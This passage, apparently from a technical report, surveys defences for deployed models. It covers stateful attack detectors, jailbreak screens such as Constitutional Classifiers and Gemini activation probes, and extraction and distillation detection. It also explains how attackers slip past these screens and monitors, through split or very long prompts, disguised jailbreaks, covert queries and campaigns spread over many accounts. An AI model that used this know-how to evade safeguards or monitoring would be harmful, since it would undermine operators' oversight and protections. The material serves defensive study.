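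The upper limit on detection falls when the operator demands fewer false alarms (a smaller α) or when the attack queries are more spread out (a larger β). But the limit is very loose. For example, in a small image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, noise of 0.01 per value moves the image by about 0.01 · √3072 ≈ 0.55. Two unrelated images whose values differ by 0.2 on average are at least 11 apart. The theorem therefore allows a detection rate of practically 100% with no false alarms. It meaningfully restricts detection only when the noise is about as large as the difference between unrelated images.

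Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, another fingerprint detector, at many thresholds on up to a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and noisier attack queries made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

Adding noise spreads an attacker's queries further apart, but it also makes them less accurate at revealing which way to change the image. The experiments confirmed that estimates from noisier queries made less progress towards fooling the classifier. An attacker therefore can't spread queries out indefinitely, which is the main reason to expect this kind of detection to have some lasting value.

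### What stateful detection cannot see

Adaptive attackers have beaten several of these defences. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against three earlier detectors, including Blacklight. AdvQDet stopped all of the same attacks, but so far the evidence for its resistance comes from its designers, and Blacklight also looked very strong in its designers' tests.

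Monitoring a service's queries won't reveal a search that the attacker runs on another model. Images that fool one classifier often fool another trained for the same task, so an attacker can do the whole search on a private model, possibly one copied from the service, and send only the finished image. As a separate defence, Chen and colleagues recommend training the classifier on misleading images made with other models. In their tests, this cut the success rate of one such attack from 74% to 14% and of another from 59% to 16%, but it nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

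The method also assumes that the attacker wants to alter a particular image. An attacker who would accept any mistake can send different images until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 tries on average, and the queries have nothing in common.

### Screening what people ask a language model

With a language model, similar queries are even weaker evidence of an attack, since honest customers such as the retailer with its 50,000 product descriptions send them too. An attacker may also not need to search for a jailbreak, because somebody else has already published one. Operators therefore add a screen, a separate classifier that blocks a conversation if it predicts that the conversation is about to produce something forbidden. Unlike a stateful detector, a screen can stop an attack on the first query, but it has to recognise forbidden content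 in whatever form it arrives.

#### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for every item on the list, and software then creates variations by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these conversations. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will turn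 out to be harmful, so it can cut the answer off midway.

The paper reports two main tests, which used different systems. In the first, about 183 active participants, out of 405 invited, spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. Even counting all their attempts together, the most successful participant got only six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

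The other test used an improved version trained only on chemical weapons. Of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, 86% worked on the model alone and fewer than 5% worked with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The impressive result against human attackers and the acceptable refusal rate therefore come from different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.7% of traffic.

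A screen can also fail because of the code that acts on its decisions. In the prototype test, the software kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

#### A cheap check on everything, a better one on the rest

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that some attacks got past the two-classifier design because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer, and neither part looked harmful alone. The attacks also made the model less capable. In one test, one attack cut a Claude model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

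Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. A lightweight check covers all traffic, and only the conversations it flags go to the stronger classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because it never refuses anything by itself. In the final version, the first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refuses 0.05%.

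The cheap check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. If ψ is the list of activations at some token, the probe's estimate that the conversation is harmful is

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate screening model with 4 billion parameters. They also average the probe's score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word does not condemn a whole conversation. For conversations that reach the second stage, the final score gives the probe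 a weight of 0.55 and the stronger classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
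| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in cost is easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few jailbreaks were found. If the final design were as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts should have turned up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, so the attempts were not all alike. Still, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions in the final round, which took about 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme also found no such method against the design with the small classifier,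 but experts outside the programme eventually did, with great effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by only about a third. These rates cover all traffic, so they may include refusals of a few real attacks. An average can also hide which users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

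### When the screen itself meets new data

A screen is a deployed model too, and it can fail badly when its inputs drift, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows. The team at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of new data. One kind was prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. This is covariate shift, because the inputs change but a harmful request is still harmful when it is surrounded by code.

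| Screen | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless very long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Probe the team selected | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
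| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 11% | 55% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose it gives each token of a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1. In a prompt with 100 tokens of each kind, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 others, the average is almost −1, and the probe misses them. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but that many harmless tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

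The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful passage counts fully however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt contains more stretches and is therefore more likely to get a high score by chance, just as running a drift test every day makes a false alarm more likely. One probe that relied on the highest scores caught every very long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

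Full language models used as judges also miss attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the very long ones. A more capable model did much better but costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a probe alone to clear or flag the obvious cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. (In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear a conversation but cannot block one alone.) The combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

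None of this solved the problem of attackers who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against them. In one test, the selected probe missed 42% of automatically disguised attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into its public Gemini services, where they can at least stop many of the less determined attempts with little computation.

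The researchers created the shift to long prompts on purpose, but it could easily happen in a real service as customers start to paste in whole codebases. The operator might not notice, because missed attacks raise no alarm and a low flag rate may be mistaken for a lack of attacks. Operators could check for this by regularly sending known attacks of different lengths through the live system and counting how many the screen catches. Operators can also cause drift themselves by updating the model. A probe reads one particular model's activations, so after an update it may no longer work and needs to be retested and probably retrained.

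### Updating a screen after an attack

No screen stops every new jailbreak, so it also matters how quickly an operator can repair the screen. With Anthropic's method, the operator can cover a newly forbidden subject by adding it to the constitution, generating fresh examples and retraining. For a new technique on a subject that is already forbidden, *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes collecting a few examples of the successful jailbreak, using "jailbreak proliferation" to generate many similar ones, and training the screening model on them.

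The paper tests this on its own benchmark. Retraining the screen substantially reduced the success of further attacks of the kind it was trained on, and of new variants, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated examples were important for recognising new variants from so few cases.

This kind of repair starts only once someone notices an attack. *Rapid Response* lists detecting jailbreaks in real time as a subject for further research. A screen that has just missed a jailbreak won't flag it as an example to work from, so the example has to come from elsewhere, such as a reward programme, a user's report, or a slower and more thorough check of a sample of old conversations. Until then, the same jailbreak may keep working for everyone who knows it.

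## Detecting attempts to copy a model from its query traffic

A screen for jailbreaks can look for forbidden answers, but an extraction attack can consist entirely of queries that the operator would willingly answer. The attacker only needs enough answers to build a copy of the model, and harmless questions work well for that. Operators therefore have to look for extraction across the whole set of queries.

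### How answers give a model away

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models on Amazon and BigML, two commercial services that let customers train a model and query it online. They attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the d features in an input x and turns it into a probability:

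p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

This rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and receives p, so each answer gives one linear equation for the d weights in w and the constant β. With d + 1 answers, the attacker can solve for all of them. If the payment-fraud classifier were a model of this type with 20 numerical features and returned its exact confidence, 21 random payments would in principle be enough to copy it.

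Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regressions on Amazon, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. They used a different method to copy two decision trees on BigML, which took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's prices, which ranged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, the largest of these attacks would have cost at most about $20. Withholding the confidence values slows copying but does not stop it. Without those values, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs.

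Nobody can solve equations like these for a large neural network, so the attacker trains a second network on the original model's answers. An attack called Knockoff Nets does this with ordinary photographs, which can be unrelated to the original model's task. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack on five image classifiers, using 100,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their copy of a traffic-sign classifier recognised 94.8% of signs correctly, compared with 98.1% for the original, although the signs' classes do not overlap with ImageNet's.

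The operator of a traffic-sign recognition service should notice a customer who sends 100,000 pictures of dogs and teapots, even though each picture is harmless. With a language model, queries meant to copy it stand out less from ordinary use. A question about thyroid medication is ordinary, and so is one about asthma. But thousands of questions spread evenly across medicine would probably look different from what patients and doctors actually ask.

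### The distances between an account's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector of the same name, which is based on the distances between an account's queries. The distances between random points in a box roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to do the same. The attacks they studied start from a few real images, or from random ones, and generate most of the rest at chosen distances. The same distances therefore recur, which produces spikes in the curve.

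For each new query, PRADA does the following:

1. It looks up the class that the model assigned to the query, and measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same account and class.
2. It adds this distance to the account's list. It stores the query for later comparisons only if the distance is not unusually small, which saves memory.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
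4. It applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how closely the remaining distances follow a bell curve.
5. It raises an alarm if the result, W, is below a threshold.

The test statistic is

W = (Σ a_i · x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants a_i come from the values one would expect in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 if the distances follow the bell curve, and spikes push it down.

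Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against four attacks on a traffic-sign classifier and three of the same attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier. On the digits, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false positives, and PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. It caught the third, which starts with 5,000 random images, after 5,560 queries. On the traffic signs, PRADA had to use a lower threshold of 0.87 to avoid all false positives, and it then missed one attack completely. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but produced many false alarms for a legitimate pattern of use, in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

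The alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to generated ones, which was too late to fully protect the digit classifier. A copy trained only on the attacker's first 100 real images already scored 83% for agreement with the original, and another 102,300 queries raised this only to 98%. Blocking the account at the alarm would have protected the traffic-sign classifier better, because a copy trained only on the attacker's first real images of signs scored just 32%.

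The false positive rates are the share of 50-query chunks with at least one alarm, averaged over several kinds of honest traffic. At a threshold of 0.90 on traffic signs, the rate was 0.6%. At that rate, an honest customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks, would still set off 0.7 false alarms on average.

Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knows exactly how PRADA works would need at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one to avoid detection. The estimate applies to an attacker with a single account. PRADA never compares accounts, and its designers acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can get around it.

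SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, also flags accounts, but it does so by counting pairs of similar queries. It uses a trained similarity encoder, much like the stateful detector for evasion attacks that Wagner worked on earlier. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

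### Queries that do not belong

Knockoff Nets generates no images, so it leaves no artificial spikes. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works well against attacks that craft queries much like adversarial examples, but is unsuitable for detecting Knockoff Nets and several other copying attacks.

Atli and colleagues instead proposed a filter in front of the model that checks whether each image belongs to the service's task. They trained it on the original model's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on new images from both sources. The table also shows how well the copies worked without the filter.

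| Original model's task | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| Eye disease, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |

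If every flagged query were refused, flagging 1% of honest queries would be far too many. Flags are more informative when counted per account. Out of 50 queries to the traffic-sign service, a copier would have about 50 flagged, while an honest customer would usually have none or one. The filter also checks each query separately, so spreading queries across many accounts does not help an attacker evade it.

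The filter works only if the service has a narrow task. Images of everyday objects look much like ImageNet photographs, so the filter could hardly separate them. Filtering is even harder for a general-purpose language model, because almost any text is a legitimate prompt.

The filter also depends on the attacker not having suitable images. Atli and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled data for almost any field. Someone who wants to copy a traffic-sign classifier can collect pictures of traffic signs, which produce a better copy and make the attacker harder to catch. If the attacker's images come from the same distribution as honest customers' images, no test of content can tell them apart, and Atli and colleagues call such an attacker "virtually undetectable". They recommend more work on marking models so that the owner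 can recognise a copy afterwards.

### Comparing a whole window with normal traffic

For language models, Liu and colleagues treat extraction as a kind of drift. Their detector embeds each query in a window of 1,500, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It then measures the distance between the window and a batch of normal traffic using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), averaged over four kernel widths. The window's score is its average distance from 20 randomly chosen normal batches. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between 1,000 pairs of normal batches, so the operator needs no examples of attacks.

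The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries, covering four published families of extraction attack. One family asks medical questions, and the normal queries are real medical conversations with ChatGPT. Another wraps questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in a fixed template, and the normal queries are the same kind of question without the template. In the remaining twelve pairs, the attack queries are text derived from Wikipedia articles, some of it random, and the normal queries come from film reviews, news, hate-speech data and other standard datasets.

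They held back a fifth of each normal dataset to measure false positives. They ran the test three times for each pair, each time with 50 windows of normal queries, 50 of attack queries only, and 50 at each of several mixtures of the two. They also adapted six other methods to use the same embeddings and windows. The table shows the share of windows that each method flagged.

| Method | What it measures | Normal windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
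|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Distance from normal batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Queries' distance from the centre of normal traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | Share of similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | How odd each text looks to a trained language model | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | Fit with clusters of normal queries | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
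| CAP | How much of the embedding space the queries cover | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between nearest neighbours | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD has by far the best balance of detections and false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of normal windows, and it flagged 5.3% when each window was compared with only one normal batch. Averaging a window's score over several batches removes much of the noise, but the threshold still comes from single comparisons, so fewer normal windows exceed it. Averaging over just five batches lowered the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

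The averages make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. The other methods ran at much higher false positive rates, so the table does not show how they would do at 0.3%. On some pairs, the simple Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than MMD. For example, it caught 98.7% of windows of news texts in which 5% of the queries were attacks, while MMD caught 28.0%. Mahalanobis flagged only 0.7% of the normal windows in that case, but on other pairs it flagged more than a third of the normal windows.

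PRADA and SEAT did even worse in their original forms, before Liu and colleagues adapted them to the new task. PRADA flagged 51.6% of normal streams and 49.0% of attack streams, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of normal accounts and 15.0% of attackers. Both methods came from work on images, and their assumptions about distances and similar pairs apparently do not hold for text.

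### What dilution does to the signal

The detector found every window that consisted only of attack queries but missed two in five when they made up 5%. The formula for MMD explains why. It uses three averages: let A be the average similarity between two normal queries, B between two attack queries, and C between a normal query and an attack query. For a window of attack queries only, the squared MMD is

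A + B − 2C

Now let attack queries make up a share p of the window. Two random queries from the window are both normal with probability (1 − p)², both attack queries with probability p², and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). Their average similarity is therefore

(1 − p)² · A + p² · B + 2p(1 − p) · C

The average similarity between the window and normal traffic is (1 − p) · A + p · C. Putting both into the formula gives

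squared MMD = A + [(1 − p)² · A + p² · B + 2p(1 − p) · C] − 2 · [(1 − p) · A + p · C] = p² · (A + B − 2C)

So the squared MMD is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of queries. If A, B and C are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.48, the squared MMD is 0.10 when every query in the window comes from the attacker, 0.001 when 10% do, and 0.00025 when 5% do.

Larger windows help because they reduce noise. When nothing has changed, chance fluctuations in the squared MMD are roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the window size, so detection depends on p² · n. If the attacker's share p halves, the operator needs a window about four times as large. The experiments fit this pattern. On five of the pairs, increasing the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised detection from 1.2% to 74.4% at a share of 5%, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at 10%.

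By the same calculation, the detector that finds a 5% share in 1,500 queries would need a window of 3.75 million queries to find a 0.1% share as reliably. A service with a million queries a day would take almost four days to receive that many, and the attacker would have sent 3,750 queries by then instead of 75. Normal traffic also changes over four days, and those differences do not shrink as the window grows. An honest new customer who supplies 1% of the traffic, with queries as unusual as the attacker's, would produce a signal 100 times as large as the attacker's.

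Testing each account separately keeps other users' traffic from diluting an attacker's queries, because an attacker who uses only one account sends nearly all of that account's queries. The operator has to wait until an account has sent enough queries to test, and an attacker who spreads the work across many accounts may never send that many from any one of them.

### When the reference data already contains the attack

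The detector assumes that its reference data contains only normal traffic. If someone was already copying the model while the operator collected this data, the data includes some of the attacker's queries. Liu and colleagues simulated this by mixing attack queries into the reference data and recalculating the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Normal windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
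|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The dilution formula predicts these numbers. If attack queries make up a share q of the reference data, the squared MMD becomes (p − q)² · (A + B − 2C), which depends only on the difference between the attack shares of the window and the reference. At q = 5%, a window with 5% attack queries matches the reference exactly and passes. A clean window is as far from the reference as a window with 10% attack queries, so the detector flags both about equally often (62.7% and 57.4%). In the last row, the detector flags almost every clean window and misses the attack.

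A sudden rise in alarms on ordinary-looking traffic might therefore mean that the reference data is contaminated. The result adds to the case against rolling reference data, which would absorb the queries from a slow, steady extraction attack. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from trusted data and controlling each update.

### Other tests of the detector

Changing the sentence encoder made little difference overall. Across five encoders, the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, and the average detection rate over all mixtures stayed between 90% and 94%. Only the hardest case, a 5% share, varied much, with detection rates from 52% to 72%.

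Liu and colleagues also tried two attackers who chose their queries with the detector in mind to copy a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Detection at a share of 5% fell from 84% to 70% for one attacker and 78% for the other, but it stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The copies also became less accurate, falling from 76% to 67% on a task where guessing gets about 50%. This is encouraging because it suggests that the best queries for copying a model also stand out. But the test covered only one task, and Liu and colleagues call it "representative rather than exhaustive". An attacker with a larger stock of realistic queries might not have to accept a worse copy.

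### How much the datasets resemble real traffic

In these experiments, normal traffic usually comes from one academic dataset, so a window contains only film reviews, for example, or only news. A real API receives contracts, code, homework and small talk in changing proportions, which makes a moderate change in the mix harder to recognise as unusual.

The results also depend heavily on which two datasets the researchers paired. When attack text derived from Wikipedia made up 5% of a window of long film reviews, the detector caught it every time, but it caught the same share only 4% of the time among SQuAD questions, which are also about Wikipedia articles. The template attack was easy to detect at every share, probably because the same wording surrounds every question. But honest companies use templates too, as the retailer does for its product descriptions.

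The medical pair is the most realistic of the fourteen because its normal queries come from real conversations with an assistant. On this pair, the detector caught 47% of windows at a share of 5%, with large differences between the three runs, and all windows at 10%. Even in this pair, the normal windows used for testing come from the same collection as the reference data. No pair includes an honest newcomer who uses the service differently, or normal traffic from a later month. The 0.3% false alarm rate therefore applies only when normal traffic does not change. The rate could be much higher in a real service, because an MMD test responds to any difference in distribution and cannot show whether a copier caused it.

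Liu and colleagues acknowledge much of this, listing drift, other languages, multi-turn conversations and real API traffic among the things they did not test. Their detector uses only the text of the queries, so an operator could add other information, such as timestamps, account details and the model's answers.

### A proof that some copying escapes every efficient monitor

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors against particular attacks, and new attacks then got past them. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asked whether a query monitor could ever come with a guarantee. In this work, an observational defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who try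 to copy the model.

The theorem covers models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, where the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. For these models, no efficient defence that meets a basic version of completeness can also be sound, provided that Learning Parity with Noise is hard enough. That problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings and is told, for each one, whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the positions if every answer were right, but nobody knows a fast method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that there is none.

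The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed that, under the same assumption, a learner can construct queries that look random to any efficient observer but are useful to the learner, who knows a secret used to make them. Even an observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples. A monitor that could recognise these queries could therefore also solve the parity problem. So a monitor that lets honest clients send random inputs must also let this copier through.

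The theorem does not cover every model. But neural networks can compute small decision trees, so the theorem also rules out an efficient monitor with a guarantee for all neural networks. The result rests on an unproven assumption, as does nearly all of modern cryptography.

A monitor can still catch copiers who use methods other than covert learning, including every attack in the experiments above. A covert learner must also be free to choose any input, and the queries in Canetti and Karchmer's construction look like uniformly random strings of bits. Honest payments contain familiar combinations of amounts, countries and devices, so the operator of the fraud classifier could refuse random combinations without losing customers. Karchmer extends the method to some other input distributions, but only for models that depend on very few of their input features.

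"Efficient" also describes how an attack scales, so an efficient attack can still need more queries than anyone would pay for. The theorem does not rule out identity checks, fees or query limits, because these do not depend on recognising a copier's queries. Atli and colleagues are sceptical of these measures too, because they think the measures only slow an attacker down and make the service less useful to everyone else.

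## Finding copying campaigns spread over many accounts

Providers usually apply fees, identity checks and query limits to one account at a time, so a copier with thousands of accounts can stay below any limit that honest customers would tolerate. With a limit of 50 exchanges a day, 20,000 accounts could collect a million exchanges a day. If the provider halved the limit, the copier would need twice as many accounts to collect as much, but the change would also halve every honest customer's allowance.

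Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy service that resold access to AI models and ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned such accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

Statistical tests on a single account's traffic also fail, because they need a hundred queries or more and a campaign can send far fewer from each account. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign in which OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four per user.

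A copier can also divide its queries among platforms, so that each platform receives only part of the campaign. The networks Anthropic describes used both Anthropic's API and outside cloud services, and mixed the copier's queries with requests from unrelated customers. If the copier's share of a platform's traffic falls to a fifth of what it was, the squared MMD falls to a twenty-fifth of its earlier value.

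### What the accounts have in common

The people running a copying campaign have to pay for its accounts, connect to them and decide what to ask. This can leave similarities between accounts that each look ordinary on their own.

| Clue | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised timing | One program is dividing its work among the accounts | A class of students starts the same exercise |
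| Shared payment details | One buyer | A company pays for its staff |
| Shared network addresses | One office or group of servers | A university or a mobile network |
| Repeated prompt structure | One program is filling in a template | Many people use the same app |
| Narrow focus on one ability | Someone is collecting training examples | A business has only one product |
| Heavy use of a cheap subscription | A team or a program is using one person's account | A programmer leaves software agents running overnight |

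A single clue is weak evidence because a large service has so many pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match on some clue once in a million times, the operator should expect about 500,000 accidental matches. Requiring a match on a second, independent clue that is equally rare reduces the expected number to 0.5. But the clues are often related. For example, colleagues at an honest company may share a payment card, an office network and working hours.

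Once the operator has grouped the linked accounts, it can test their combined traffic as if it came from one customer. The 16,000 prompts in OpenAI's case would fill ten of Liu and colleagues' 1,500-query windows. However, linking can group accounts that have nothing in common. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network address with C, then A and C end up in the same group. The operator therefore also needs evidence about the individual accounts, especially when a proxy service mixes copiers with other customers.

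In an approximate example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. A business might well send this prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

### The first disclosures

In February 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the company's Gemini model reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A model's reasoning is the text it produces while working through a task, before its final answer. Providers often show customers only a summary, because the full text is valuable training material. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US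 House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. OpenAI had first investigated such copying with Microsoft after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed of these reports. It described over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

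| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
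| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. But the exchanges were probably spread very unevenly. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, or more than 3,400 exchanges per account. Usage limits might have caught some of those accounts, but Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

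Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. This is consistent with trying to copy the best model available, but many honest developers also switch quickly to a new model.

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused China of industrial-scale distillation through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to the security association ASIS International.

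### Six companies named, and a campaign in July

Three US agencies published a joint advisory in September: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies recommend three actions:

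1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs include heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less.
3. Share information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign none of them sees in full.

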